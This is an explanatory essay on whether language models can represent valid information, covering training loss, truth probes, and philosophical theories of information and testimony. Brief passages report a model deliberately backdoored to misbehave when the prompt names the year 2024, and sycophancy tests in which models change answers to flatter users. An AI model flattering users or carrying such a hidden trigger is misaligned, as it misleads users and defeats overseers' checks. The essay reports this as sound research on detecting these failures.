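# Can machine learning systems be given an internal notion of valid information?

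## How a language model is trained and how its internal states are read

Valid information is information that one is entitled to rely on. A machine learning system would have an internal notion of it if something in the system's workings distinguished valid information from invalid information, and if the system used that distinction. The question arises mostly for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on text of every quality and produce answers that people act on.

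Developers could try to tell a language model which information is good by writing down a definition, but people have no single definition to give it. A claim can be true, justified, reliably sourced or accepted by competent people, and these standards can conflict. Developers could instead collect a few thousand true statements and a few thousand false ones, label each as true or false, and let the model learn the difference, much as an e-mail filter learns to recognise spam. The labels, however, can be no better than the people or answer keys that supply them. A more basic obstacle is that most of a language model's training involves no verdicts on truth.

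### What next-token prediction rewards

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers run the model on an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly documented models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

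At each position in the text the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Training adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to make the loss smaller, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Nobody has to mark anything as right or wrong, because the "correct answer" is the next word in the corpus, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*.

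Suppose a web page contains the false sentence "People use only ten percent of their brains". After "People use only", one model gives the token "ten" a probability of 0.8 and has a loss of 0.22. Another gives it 0.05, perhaps because its predictions fit the biology better, and has a loss of 3.0. Training on this page raises the second model's probability for "ten". If a different page calls the ten-percent claim a myth, training also pushes the model to predict that on similar pages. A model lowers its loss by predicting which words appear in which contexts.

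This had visible effects in early models. *Truthful AI* (2021) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, reproduced human misconceptions on questions such as what share of the brain people use. It predicts that a larger model would only get better at imitating these misconceptions. The test set *TruthfulQA* (2021) contains such questions, chosen so that the training objective does not reward correct answers.

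The pre-training loss still favours truth wherever the training texts do. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model also has to fill the gap in "The square root of 4 is" and in a sentence saying who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Most texts get such things right, so a model that tracks the facts will predict the texts well. Whether this is enough to produce a general internal standard is an open question that the loss formula cannot settle.

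Cleaning up the text would not settle it either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a well-trained model should still produce certain errors even if its training text contained none. Their proof goes through a yes-or-no task they call Is-It-Valid: take a pile made up half of valid texts and half of random errors, and sort one half from the other. Any language model can do this after a fashion. One accepts a text if the probability the model assigns to it exceeds a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Generating and sorting are then connected by an inequality:

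error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of text that the model places above the threshold and the share that belongs there. Ordinary pre-training keeps δ small. Birthdays show how poor sorting leads to errors in generated text. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday often enough can't reliably tell the right date from the wrong ones and must therefore make mistakes when it generates one. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

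So every language model's probabilities provide a crude way to sort valid texts from errors. But the proof takes that division as given from outside, and it assumes that all the training text is valid. Real training text includes falsehoods, so a high probability may mean only that a claim is popular.

### What post-training adds

Pre-training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Barolo notes that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, so it might follow a request for a translation with another request, as if filling out a worksheet. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce responses, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The *International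 AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes scores based on human preferences from scores based on verifiable results, which suit mathematics and code because a program can check the outcome. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, one of which combined following instructions with abstention (declining to answer).

Post-training is the first stage at which the quality of a model's output is judged. Kalai and colleagues report that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also observe that most of the tests developers care about give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing. Post-training scores the output without inspecting how the model arrived at it. A model can therefore earn a high score by tracking the truth or by tracking what the raters believe.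 Where the raters are right, nobody can tell from the answers alone which of these the model is doing, and this is the main reason for examining its internal states.

### Activations, layers and probes

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of processing steps, called layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small post-trained model from Meta that appears in many experiments, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token at each of them, or about 131,000 numbers for every token it reads. Most current language models build the list up by addition, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

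activation after a layer = activation before it + what attention adds + what the feed-forward block adds

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block transforms that information and often supplies stored facts. Barolo explains that the word "bank" therefore starts with the same numbers in every sentence but ends with different ones depending on whether "river" or "money" is nearby. To study a whole statement, researchers usually take the activation at its last token, often the full stop, because information from all the earlier tokens can have reached it.

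A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from these activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the name, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If true and false statements separate along that direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

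The procedure is easier to follow with activations of two numbers instead of 4,096. A researcher runs a set of labelled statements through the model. The true ones have a mean activation of (2, 1) and the false ones (0, 1). Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives the direction (2, 0). The probe scores an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and adding the products. The true mean scores 2×2 + 0×1 = 4 and the false mean scores 0, so the threshold goes halfway between them, at 2. A new statement with the activation (1.6, 3) scores 2×1.6 + 0×3 = 3.2, which is above 2, so the probe classes it as true.

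This is the difference-of-means method. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) instead uses logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the labels, but applies the result in much the same way.

In the toy example, the new activation had a 3 in second place, where both training means had a 1, but this had no effect on the probe's output. The probe classifies even activations quite unlike those used to build it. Nothing in the arithmetic is specific to truth, either. If the researcher had labelled the statements by whether they concern Europe, the same steps would have produced a Europe direction, and if most of the true statements in the set happened to concern Europe, the two directions could be hard to tell apart. One partial safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels. Barez and colleagues warn that if it does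 nearly as well as the first, the first result may owe more to the flexibility of the classifier than to the model.

Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one. If three true statements score 4, 3.2 and 1.5, and three false ones score 2, 1 and 0, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some probes have an AUROC near 0, which means they separate the two groups well but score the false items higher.

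Transfer is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another kind. A researcher might train a probe on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", then apply it unchanged to sentences containing "not", or to sums. Transfer is a much harder test than accuracy on new statements of the same kind, because a probe that relies on some peculiarity of its training set should fail when that peculiarity is absent.

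### Decodable and used

A high AUROC, even with good transfer, shows that a probe can decode truth from the activations, but not that the model uses this information. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be responding to a different property that correlates with the labelled one. Researchers have to intervene in the model to find out whether it uses the information.

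In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and watch what changes. In the toy example, adding (2, 0) to the average activation for false statements, (0, 1), gives the average for true ones, (2, 1). If the model then treats a false statement as true, the direction has some influence on its behaviour.

In patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they might record the activations for "The city of Paris is in France", then run the model on a false sentence about Paris and overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the recorded one. If the model's verdict on the second sentence flips, something in the copied activation helped cause the new verdict. Researchers can repeat this at other layers and tokens to find where activations affect the verdict.

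A related test deletes the direction instead. Removing the part of (1.6, 3) that lies along (2, 0) leaves (0, 3). The researcher then checks whether the model gets worse at some task. A clear decline suggests that the model was using the information. If performance holds steady, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using it, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere in another form.

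Information that can be decoded from a model's internal states is not always information the model uses. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction that separated true from false across many domains, yet steering along it made a model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. A signal the model does not use can still be enough for someone who only wants to detect a problem. Barez and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A simple linear detector picked out the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, whatever role the detected signal played in the mechanism. But a model holds and uses a standard of valid information only if it also passes the tests by intervention.

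### Three different targets

In this literature, "truth" can mean at least three things that a probe could be trained to detect, and studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different ones.

Statement truth is a property of the text a model reads. Poulis and colleagues study it by feeding in sentences about cities or sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and testing whether the true ones can be distinguished from the false ones by the model's activations.

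Answer correctness is a property of the model's own output. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model had one. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A probe for answer correctness would have to flag those dates as wrong from the accompanying activations.

A model is honest when its output matches what it represents as true. Ying and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They first recorded the model's answer to the question alone, then asked again with an invented biography in which the user claims, for instance, a doctorate in mathematics and names a preferred answer. Sycophancy is the habit of changing an answer to agree with the user, and they counted a switch to the user's choice as a sycophantic lie. That label is debatable, since a mathematician's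 opinion is evidence about mathematics and the switch could be reasonable deference. But the design does separate honesty from accuracy. A model that repeats a misconception it has absorbed is honest but wrong. It gives a correct answer dishonestly if it drops its own mistaken answer to flatter a user who happens to be right. A probe that does well on sentences about cities may therefore be little help in detecting flattery, without either result contradicting the other.

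Researchers who use these tools disagree about what an internal standard of validity would consist of. Some hold that models already represent truth, and that what remains is to find that representation and read it. Others think truth probes detect a different property, which correlates with truth in ordinary test sentences but not in harder ones. A third group proposes that the model judge sources and believe each claim to the extent that its source's record justifies. The least demanding view is that a model needs no notion of validity beyond calibrated confidence, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

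## Why people cannot hand over a definition of valid information

If people could define valid information, researchers could settle much of this disagreement by checking whether anything inside a model matches the definition. Information theory looks like a natural place to find a definition, because it has an exact measure of information that language models already use. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the pre-training loss on a token is the amount of information the theory assigns to that token.

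### What the measures of information leave out

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, wanted to know how much capacity a channel such as a telephone line needs to carry messages. His measure depends only on how probable a signal is, and rarer signals carry more information. Shannon considered meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel quoted that remark and set out to measure how much a sentence says, which Shannon had left aside.

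Their idea is that a sentence informs by ruling out possibilities. They imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible results. The sentence "a is a young man and b is a young woman" leaves four results open, because c could be anyone, and rules out the other 60. The less probable a sentence is, the more it rules out. One of their two measures, inf, expresses this as

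inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of the sentence s before any evidence comes in. If all 64 census results are equally probable, the sentence about a and b has a probability of 4/64 and carries 4 bits. Two tosses of a fair coin cover the whole range:

| Sentence | p(s) | inf(s) |
|---|---|---|
| The first toss landed heads or tails | 1 | 0 |
| At least one toss landed heads | 3/4 | 0.42 |
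| The first toss landed heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both tosses landed heads | 1/4 | 2 |
| The first toss landed heads and did not land heads | 0 | infinite |

The amounts of information in the table don't depend on how the coin landed. If both tosses came up tails, "both tosses landed heads" is false but still carries 2 bits. The contradiction in the last row carries the most information because it rules out every possibility. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that a self-contradictory sentence "asserts too much; it is too informative to be ...". The equation 17 × 19 = 323 carries no information, since it holds in every possible world. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had in mind an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, and they allowed that the equation might tell an ordinary person a good deal.

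This is a coherent measure of how much a sentence claims, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to rely on, because a liar who picks improbable falsehoods will score very well.

### Whether false information is information

Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, takes the infinite value for contradictions as a sign that the theory is fundamentally flawed, and proposes one that requires information to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), he defines information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful. Philosophers call the truth requirement the veridicality thesis. It implies that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's comparison.

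Floridi also replaces the formula. A statement's informativeness is

1 − (distance from the actual situation)²

The distance is 0 for a statement that fits the situation exactly, 1 for a statement that would be true whatever happened, and −1 for a contradiction. A statement scores 1 at distance 0 and 0 at either extreme, which removes the paradox. If there are nine people in a library, "There are nine people in the library" scores 1. "There is someone in the library" is also true, but it scores much lower because it fits so many other situations.

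The main objection is to Floridi's argument that "false information" works like "false policeman" rather than "false proposition". A false policeman isn't a policeman, whereas a false proposition is still a proposition. Floridi tests whether such a phrase splits into two claims. "The earth has two moons" is a proposition and is false, so "false proposition" splits. But he denies that the sentence is both information and false, and concludes that "false information" doesn't split. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, reply that this last step assumes what the test was supposed to prove, because anyone who thinks falsehoods can be information will say that "false information" splits too.

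Critics also argue that the veridicality thesis conflicts with how scientists talk about information. Psychologists study how people come to believe false information, and computer scientists say that a computer processes information whether its data are true or false. If Floridi were right, both groups would be mistaken about their own subject, and computers would have to count as misinformation processors too. Lundgren gives the example of a jury that hears two contradictory testimonies. Under the thesis, the jurors could not say which testimony is information until they had worked out which is true. It is more natural to say that they have two pieces of information, one of them false. Lundgren would keep true information as a subtype, which seems to lose nothing that Floridi needs. Philosophers still disagree about the thesis, and *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (de Medeiros,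 2026) reviews the theory's commitments and the objections to it.

Even if Floridi is right that valid information must be true, his definition gives little help in instructing a machine. His formula requires the distance between a statement and the actual situation, and anyone who can supply that distance already knows the situation. His theory explicitly assumes that every source is genuine and every channel is free of noise, to set aside the sceptical problems that a language model faces on every web page.

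A false statement can be more useful to a person than a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false statement "There will be 201 guests" would help the caterer much more than the true statement "There will be between 100 and 200 guests."

### Four standards, and a case where they part

A person can be entitled to rely on something that turns out to be false. In an example from Scarantino and Piccinini, a doorbell rings and the person inside goes to open the door, but some children rang the bell and ran away. The person was mistaken in expecting a visitor, but the expectation was reasonable because a ringing doorbell makes a visitor much more probable.

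Truth is only one of the standards behind "valid information". A claim is true if things are as it describes them. It is justified for a person if their evidence supports it well enough. It is reliably sourced if it comes from someone or something that is usually right about such matters. It is accepted by competent people if most of those who know the field agree with it. The claim that Paris is in France meets all four standards, so it is easy to forget that they are different.

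They disagreed about continental drift around 1930. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, had argued since 1912 that the continents were once joined and had moved apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America, and to rocks and fossils that continued across the Atlantic. Most geologists, particularly in the United States, rejected the idea. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to push continents through solid rock. Wegener also believed Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the real figure is a few centimetres.

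Was continental drift valid information in 1930? The central claim was true, though the mechanism and speeds Wegener proposed were wrong. Whether the claim was justified is hard to say even now. The fossils were good evidence, but geologists could explain them by land bridges that had since sunk, and nobody had established a force that could move continents. The source, Wegener, was a capable scientist working outside his own field. Most competent people rejected drift until evidence from the sea floor changed their minds in the 1960s. A conscientious person labelling statements for a classifier in 1930 would have marked "the continents move" as false.

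The labeller could not have avoided this by deciding to judge by truth alone, because in 1930 the only way to tell what was true was from evidence, sources and the opinion of geologists.

### Why combining the standards does not help

Combining several standards does not guarantee an adequate definition either. Many philosophers used to hold that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can meet all three conditions without being knowledge.

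In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it. In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers "either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona", having picked the city at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith again has a true, well-supported belief that isn't knowledge.

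Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to rule out this sort of luck, but none has won general agreement. Such luck does little harm to labels, because Smith's conclusion is true and a labeller would rightly mark it true. But post-training that scores only the final answer would reward Smith's reasoning despite its false step, and the next time he reasons like that he will probably be wrong.

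A deeper difficulty is how anyone could start defining valid information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* states it as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? Sorting true propositions from false ones seems to require a method, but choosing a good method seems to require some known truths to test it on. The problem goes back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Roderick Chisholm revived it in the twentieth century and saw only three responses. A particularist starts from particular truths and works out a method from them. A methodist starts from a method and uses it to decide particular cases. A sceptic says that neither question can be answered before the other, so neither can be answered at all.

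A developer who collects labelled statements is close to particularism, and one who writes down a rule such as "believe peer-reviewed journals" is close to methodism. Chisholm thought that each of the three positions begs the question against the others, including the sceptic's, since the sceptic merely assumes that there is no independent place to start. He still sided with the particularists, arguing that a general rule adopted before looking at any cases is arbitrary, and that the empiricist rule he examined would have thrown out much of what people plainly know. But he conceded that "the problem of the criterion has no solution".

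Some more optimistic philosophers propose starting with particular judgments and general principles, and revising either whenever they conflict, until they fit together as well as possible. The sciences have improved their methods in roughly this way. But the standard is never finished, so people can give a developer only its current version.

### Trusting other people

Hardly anyone applies these standards directly to the world. Most of what a person knows about history, medicine or distant countries comes from what other people have said or written, which philosophers call testimony.

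David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that testimony deserves belief only as far as experience has shown that reports of that kind agree with the facts. Thomas Reid answered in 1764 that people naturally trust one another. He argued that if trust came from experience, small children would trust the least, but they trust the most.

Hume and Reid disagree about whether trust has to be earned before it is given. Hume's view requires a great deal of checking, but nobody has compared more than a small fraction of what they have been told with the facts, and much of what people call checking is looking up another report. Reid's view makes it easier to explain how anyone learns anything, but it leaves the hearer exposed to liars, and he had to add that experience teaches people when to withhold trust. A model trained only on text is worse off than the hearer in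 either account, because it can compare reports only with other reports. Bayesian treatments of sources make Hume's proposal precise by giving each source a probability of being right, but they still need a basis for those probabilities.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered how a novice who can't judge a subject could choose between two experts who contradict each other. He thought the novice still has evidence to use. The novice may notice that one expert answers the other's objections better, even without following every argument. The novice may also be able to find out which side other experts take, compare the two experts' credentials, and consider who stands to gain. The best evidence, when it is available, is a track record. Someone who could never predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

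Each of these can mislead. Goldman argued that agreement counts only to the extent that people reached it at least partly independently. If a hundred followers repeat whatever their guru says, they add nothing to the guru's own word. Track records help only where the facts eventually become plain. A novice who followed this advice on continental drift in 1930 would have reasonably but wrongly rejected Wegener's theory. More geologists opposed it than supported it, and its opponents had better credentials. Jeffreys had calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents, and no successful prediction supported the theory.

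### Procedures in place of a definition

Institutions that have to decide what information to rely on adopt a procedure, even though philosophers have not agreed on a definition of valid information. They often say openly that the procedure isn't a test of truth.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable published source. Editors may not contradict the sources just because they are sure the sources are wrong. For years the policy said that the threshold was "verifiability, not truth". Editors following this policy in 1930 would have described continental drift as a minority hypothesis.

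Under the federal rules of evidence in the United States, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Courts still exclude some relevant evidence. Hearsay, roughly a statement made outside the court and offered as proof of what it asserts, is generally inadmissible, largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Courts also exclude what a client confided to a lawyer, for reasons unrelated to reliability. The amount of proof required depends on what is at stake, so evidence that is sufficient to make a defendant pay damages may be too weak to send that defendant to prison.

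In July 2025 the US government tried something closer to a definition. An executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, one of them called "truth-seeking". Under this principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order does not specify who decides what is accurate or which information is reliable. The guidance that the Office of Management and Budget issued that December relied largely on contract terms and documents supplied by vendors, so it also used a procedure in place of a definition.

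One group of researchers tried to define truth-seeking and gave up on a positive definition. Their paper, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts and asked whether Copernicus is right. If it has absorbed the Church's view and says that the sun goes round the earth, it is honest, but it has not sought the truth. The researchers instead listed seven failures, including confirmation bias, parroting common wisdom, and writing too vaguely to be proved wrong. They found promising measures for six. When they trained models to improve on one measure, the training was useless or harmful on other measures about half the time. They present these results as preliminary, but if truth-seeking were one property, training for one part of it should have helped the other parts more often.

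Formal mathematics is the exception. A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed list of rules. This procedure is also the definition of a valid proof, so people can hand over the standard in full, without relying on any expert's reputation.

A proof checker's guarantee is relative to the axioms. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees under Euclid's axioms, but not in other consistent geometries. If the axioms contain a hidden contradiction, the checker will approve a proof of anything. Someone also has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure assigns zero information to any theorem once the axioms are given. On that measure, the claims whose validity people can specify completely give no information about which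 possible world is the real one. For example, a checker can confirm that 17 × 19 = 323 but cannot determine whether the continents move.

### What misinformation classifiers measure

Developers have nevertheless built many systems on the assumption that people can supply the standard for ordinary claims. These classifiers use labels provided by people to sort posts and news articles into information and misinformation. In *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, Yee argues that it is unclear what the classifiers measure.

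Yee borrows two questions from the study of psychological tests. An intelligence test can fail because it rests on a poor idea of intelligence, or because it does not capture that idea. Similarly, one can ask whether a classifier's concept of misinformation is legitimate, and then whether the classifier tracks that concept in a way that serves the people concerned. Reviews report accuracy scores above 90 percent for many such systems, but high accuracy shows only that a classifier agrees with its labels, so it does not settle either question.

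The studies that Yee examines took their labels from very different sources. One team used a list of low-credibility websites drawn up by journalists and researchers. Another paid members of the public to rate rumours that followed an earthquake in Chile. A third relied on volunteers from a website that rebuts climate myths, and a fourth used the verdicts of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Researchers also define misinformation differently. Some count anything false, others anything that contradicts the scientific consensus, and others anything that rests on a fallacy. In a survey of 4,407 members of the public in four countries, 69 percent thought of misinformation as information designed to mislead, which can include true statements.

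Even a single group's verdicts change over time. *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* (2023) describes how, for most of 2020, Western media dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan as a conspiracy theory. Early in 2021, fact-checkers and journalists began to treat it as an open question, although nothing about the origin of the virus had changed. The same article describes a training set of about 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations, with 95 percent of the claims labelled as misinformation. That proportion makes sense because these organisations look into dubious claims, but it means a program could match 95 percent of the labels by labelling every claim as misinformation.

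Yee's remedy is to make the labelling democratic, with labellers who represent the people a classifier affects and with as much consent from those people as possible. By Yee's criteria, a classifier would be valid in an isolated community where everyone believes in astrology, even if it flagged every criticism of astrology as misinformation. Yee considers the objection that it might also flag an astronomer's warning about an approaching asteroid, but still judges the classifier valid.

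In a second imaginary case, eighteenth-century physicians train a classifier to flag anyone who calls bloodletting ineffective. Yee rejects this one because patients who suffered from the treatment had no say. This seems to be the wrong reason, because if every patient had shared the physicians' faith in bloodletting, the classifier would have passed Yee's test, and the treatment would have killed just as many of them.

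Yee's criticism is stronger than the proposed remedy. Yee is right that a good score against labels doesn't show that the labels are correct, and that "misinformation" covers several things that don't always occur together. But these points don't show that a classifier has nothing to get right except the preferences of the people around it. The Chilean team started with seven confirmed stories and seven that turned out to be false, and for rumours of that kind, what happened depends little on the community's values.

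### Learning without a definition

A good reply to most of this is that nobody needs a definition. Children learn to recognise dogs by seeing dogs. Few adults could define "game" or "chair" in a way that withstands counterexamples, yet they use both words without trouble. Gettier's own argument depends on this ability to apply a concept without defining it. His readers agree, without consulting a definition of knowledge, that Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. That is how they can tell that the old definition fails. Machine learning is a technology for learning concepts from examples in the same way. If people can recognise valid information when they see it, a model might learn to recognise it from their judgements, and the lack of a definition would not be an obstacle.

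This seems right as far as it goes, and it is why the question is still worth asking, but it leaves open whose verdicts to use. People who disagree about whether an animal is a dog can usually settle it by looking, which is harder to do with information. The fact-checkers of 2020, the geologists of 1930 and the staff of Xinhua would each supply different examples, and a model that learned perfectly from any of them would inherit that group's mistakes, unless it could somehow learn what is valid from labels that are partly wrong.

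It also leaves open what the model will do beyond its examples, even if every label in the training set is correct. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also what reference books say, what experts accept and what most web pages repeat. A model trained on such statements could learn any of these concepts instead of truth and make no errors. To distinguish truth from the others, the training set would need truths that current experts reject. Some of those are probably in circulation now, but nobody is in a position to label them.

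## The view that models already represent truth

The labelling problem would matter much less if language models had already learned to tell truth from falsehood during pre-training. Many researchers think they have. If so, labels only have to be good enough to locate a distinction the model already makes, and researchers might even be able to locate it without labels.

### Why truth would help to predict text

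The training text comes from millions of people who make mistakes and tell lies, but nearly all of them are describing the same world. The same rivers, wars and prices appear in documents that have little else in common. It would be simpler for a model to learn one account of the world, and treat each writer's errors and even most fiction as small departures from it, than to learn separately what each kind of writer is likely to write about each of these things.

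Tracking people's beliefs would not predict text as well as tracking the truth. Suppose a travel diary describes a family setting out on a Monday for a museum they all believe is open, but the museum is closed on Mondays. The next line probably reports a locked door. Nobody in the story expects that, so a model needs the facts about the museum to predict it.

Truth also affects what writers say after a statement. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of a text containing "The sun orbits the Earth", which may well go on to call this a past misconception. A text containing "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to discuss the other planets next. To predict both continuations well, a model must somehow represent the first sentence as false and the second as true.

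Models learn facts about the world that nobody labelled for them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, cites Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations contain a representation of the board. The paper also reports that larger language models answer related questions more consistently, as one would expect if they drew on a single stored fact.

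This is a good argument that a truth signal would be worth having, but it can't show that training produces one. A model might get most of the benefit from something simpler, such as a record of which claims are common. Between 2022 and 2023, four groups looked for the signal directly.

### Reading truth from the activations

Azaria and Mitchell built a set of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they used a table to write true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting values from other rows, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the sentences through two Meta models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, and recorded the activations at five of each model's 32 layers. They trained a classifier, a small neural network more flexible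 than a linear probe, on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about the training topics.

At the best layer, the classifier was right 71 percent of the time on OPT and 83 percent on LLaMA-2, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On LLaMA-2 it reached 92 percent for cities but only 69 percent for chemical elements, perhaps because the training text has more about cities. When Azaria and Mitchell instead asked OPT whether the sentences were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it was right about 54 percent of the time, which suggests that its activations carried information missing from its answers.

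The classifier also relied on more than how probable the model found each sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the flat-Earth sentence is shorter and more familiar. But the classifier gave the flat-Earth sentence a 3 percent chance of being true and the other 62 percent.

The classifier was less accurate on sentences that OPT had written, reaching at most 64 percent on 245 of them. Accuracy rose to about 71 percent after Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to set a better threshold. GPT-4, a much stronger model, got 84 percent on the same sentences when asked directly whether they were true. Azaria and Mitchell decoded information from OPT and LLaMA-2 but did not intervene in either model, so their results do not show whether the models use what the classifier found.

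### Finding the signal without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already attempted the more ambitious task of finding the signal without giving the probe true-or-false labels. They avoided human labels because people can't label errors they can't detect, and a model trained to produce answers people rate highly may learn to make such errors.

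Contrast-Consistent Search relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Few other properties of a sentence behave like this, so if sentences and their negations consistently take opposite values along a direction in a model's activations, that direction may represent truth.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes out the question once with the answer "Yes", which is x+, and once with "No", which is x−, and records the model's activations for both. One obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, p(x+) or p(x−), meant as the probability that the text is true. Training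 adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Here is the loss for several probes on the question about cats:

| p(x+), "Yes" | p(x−), "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
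|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probes in the two rows have the same loss, although only the first is right about cats. The method can therefore divide answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues treated as true whichever group gave the higher accuracy. They suggested that statements joined by "and" could be used to identify the true group without labels.

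"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of its method on six models and ten sets of questions, which covered classifying film reviews as positive or negative as well as factual and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of these sets, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent, so the activations contained much information that the unsupervised method missed. Directions also transferred between tasks, with a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaging 71.8 percent on the others.

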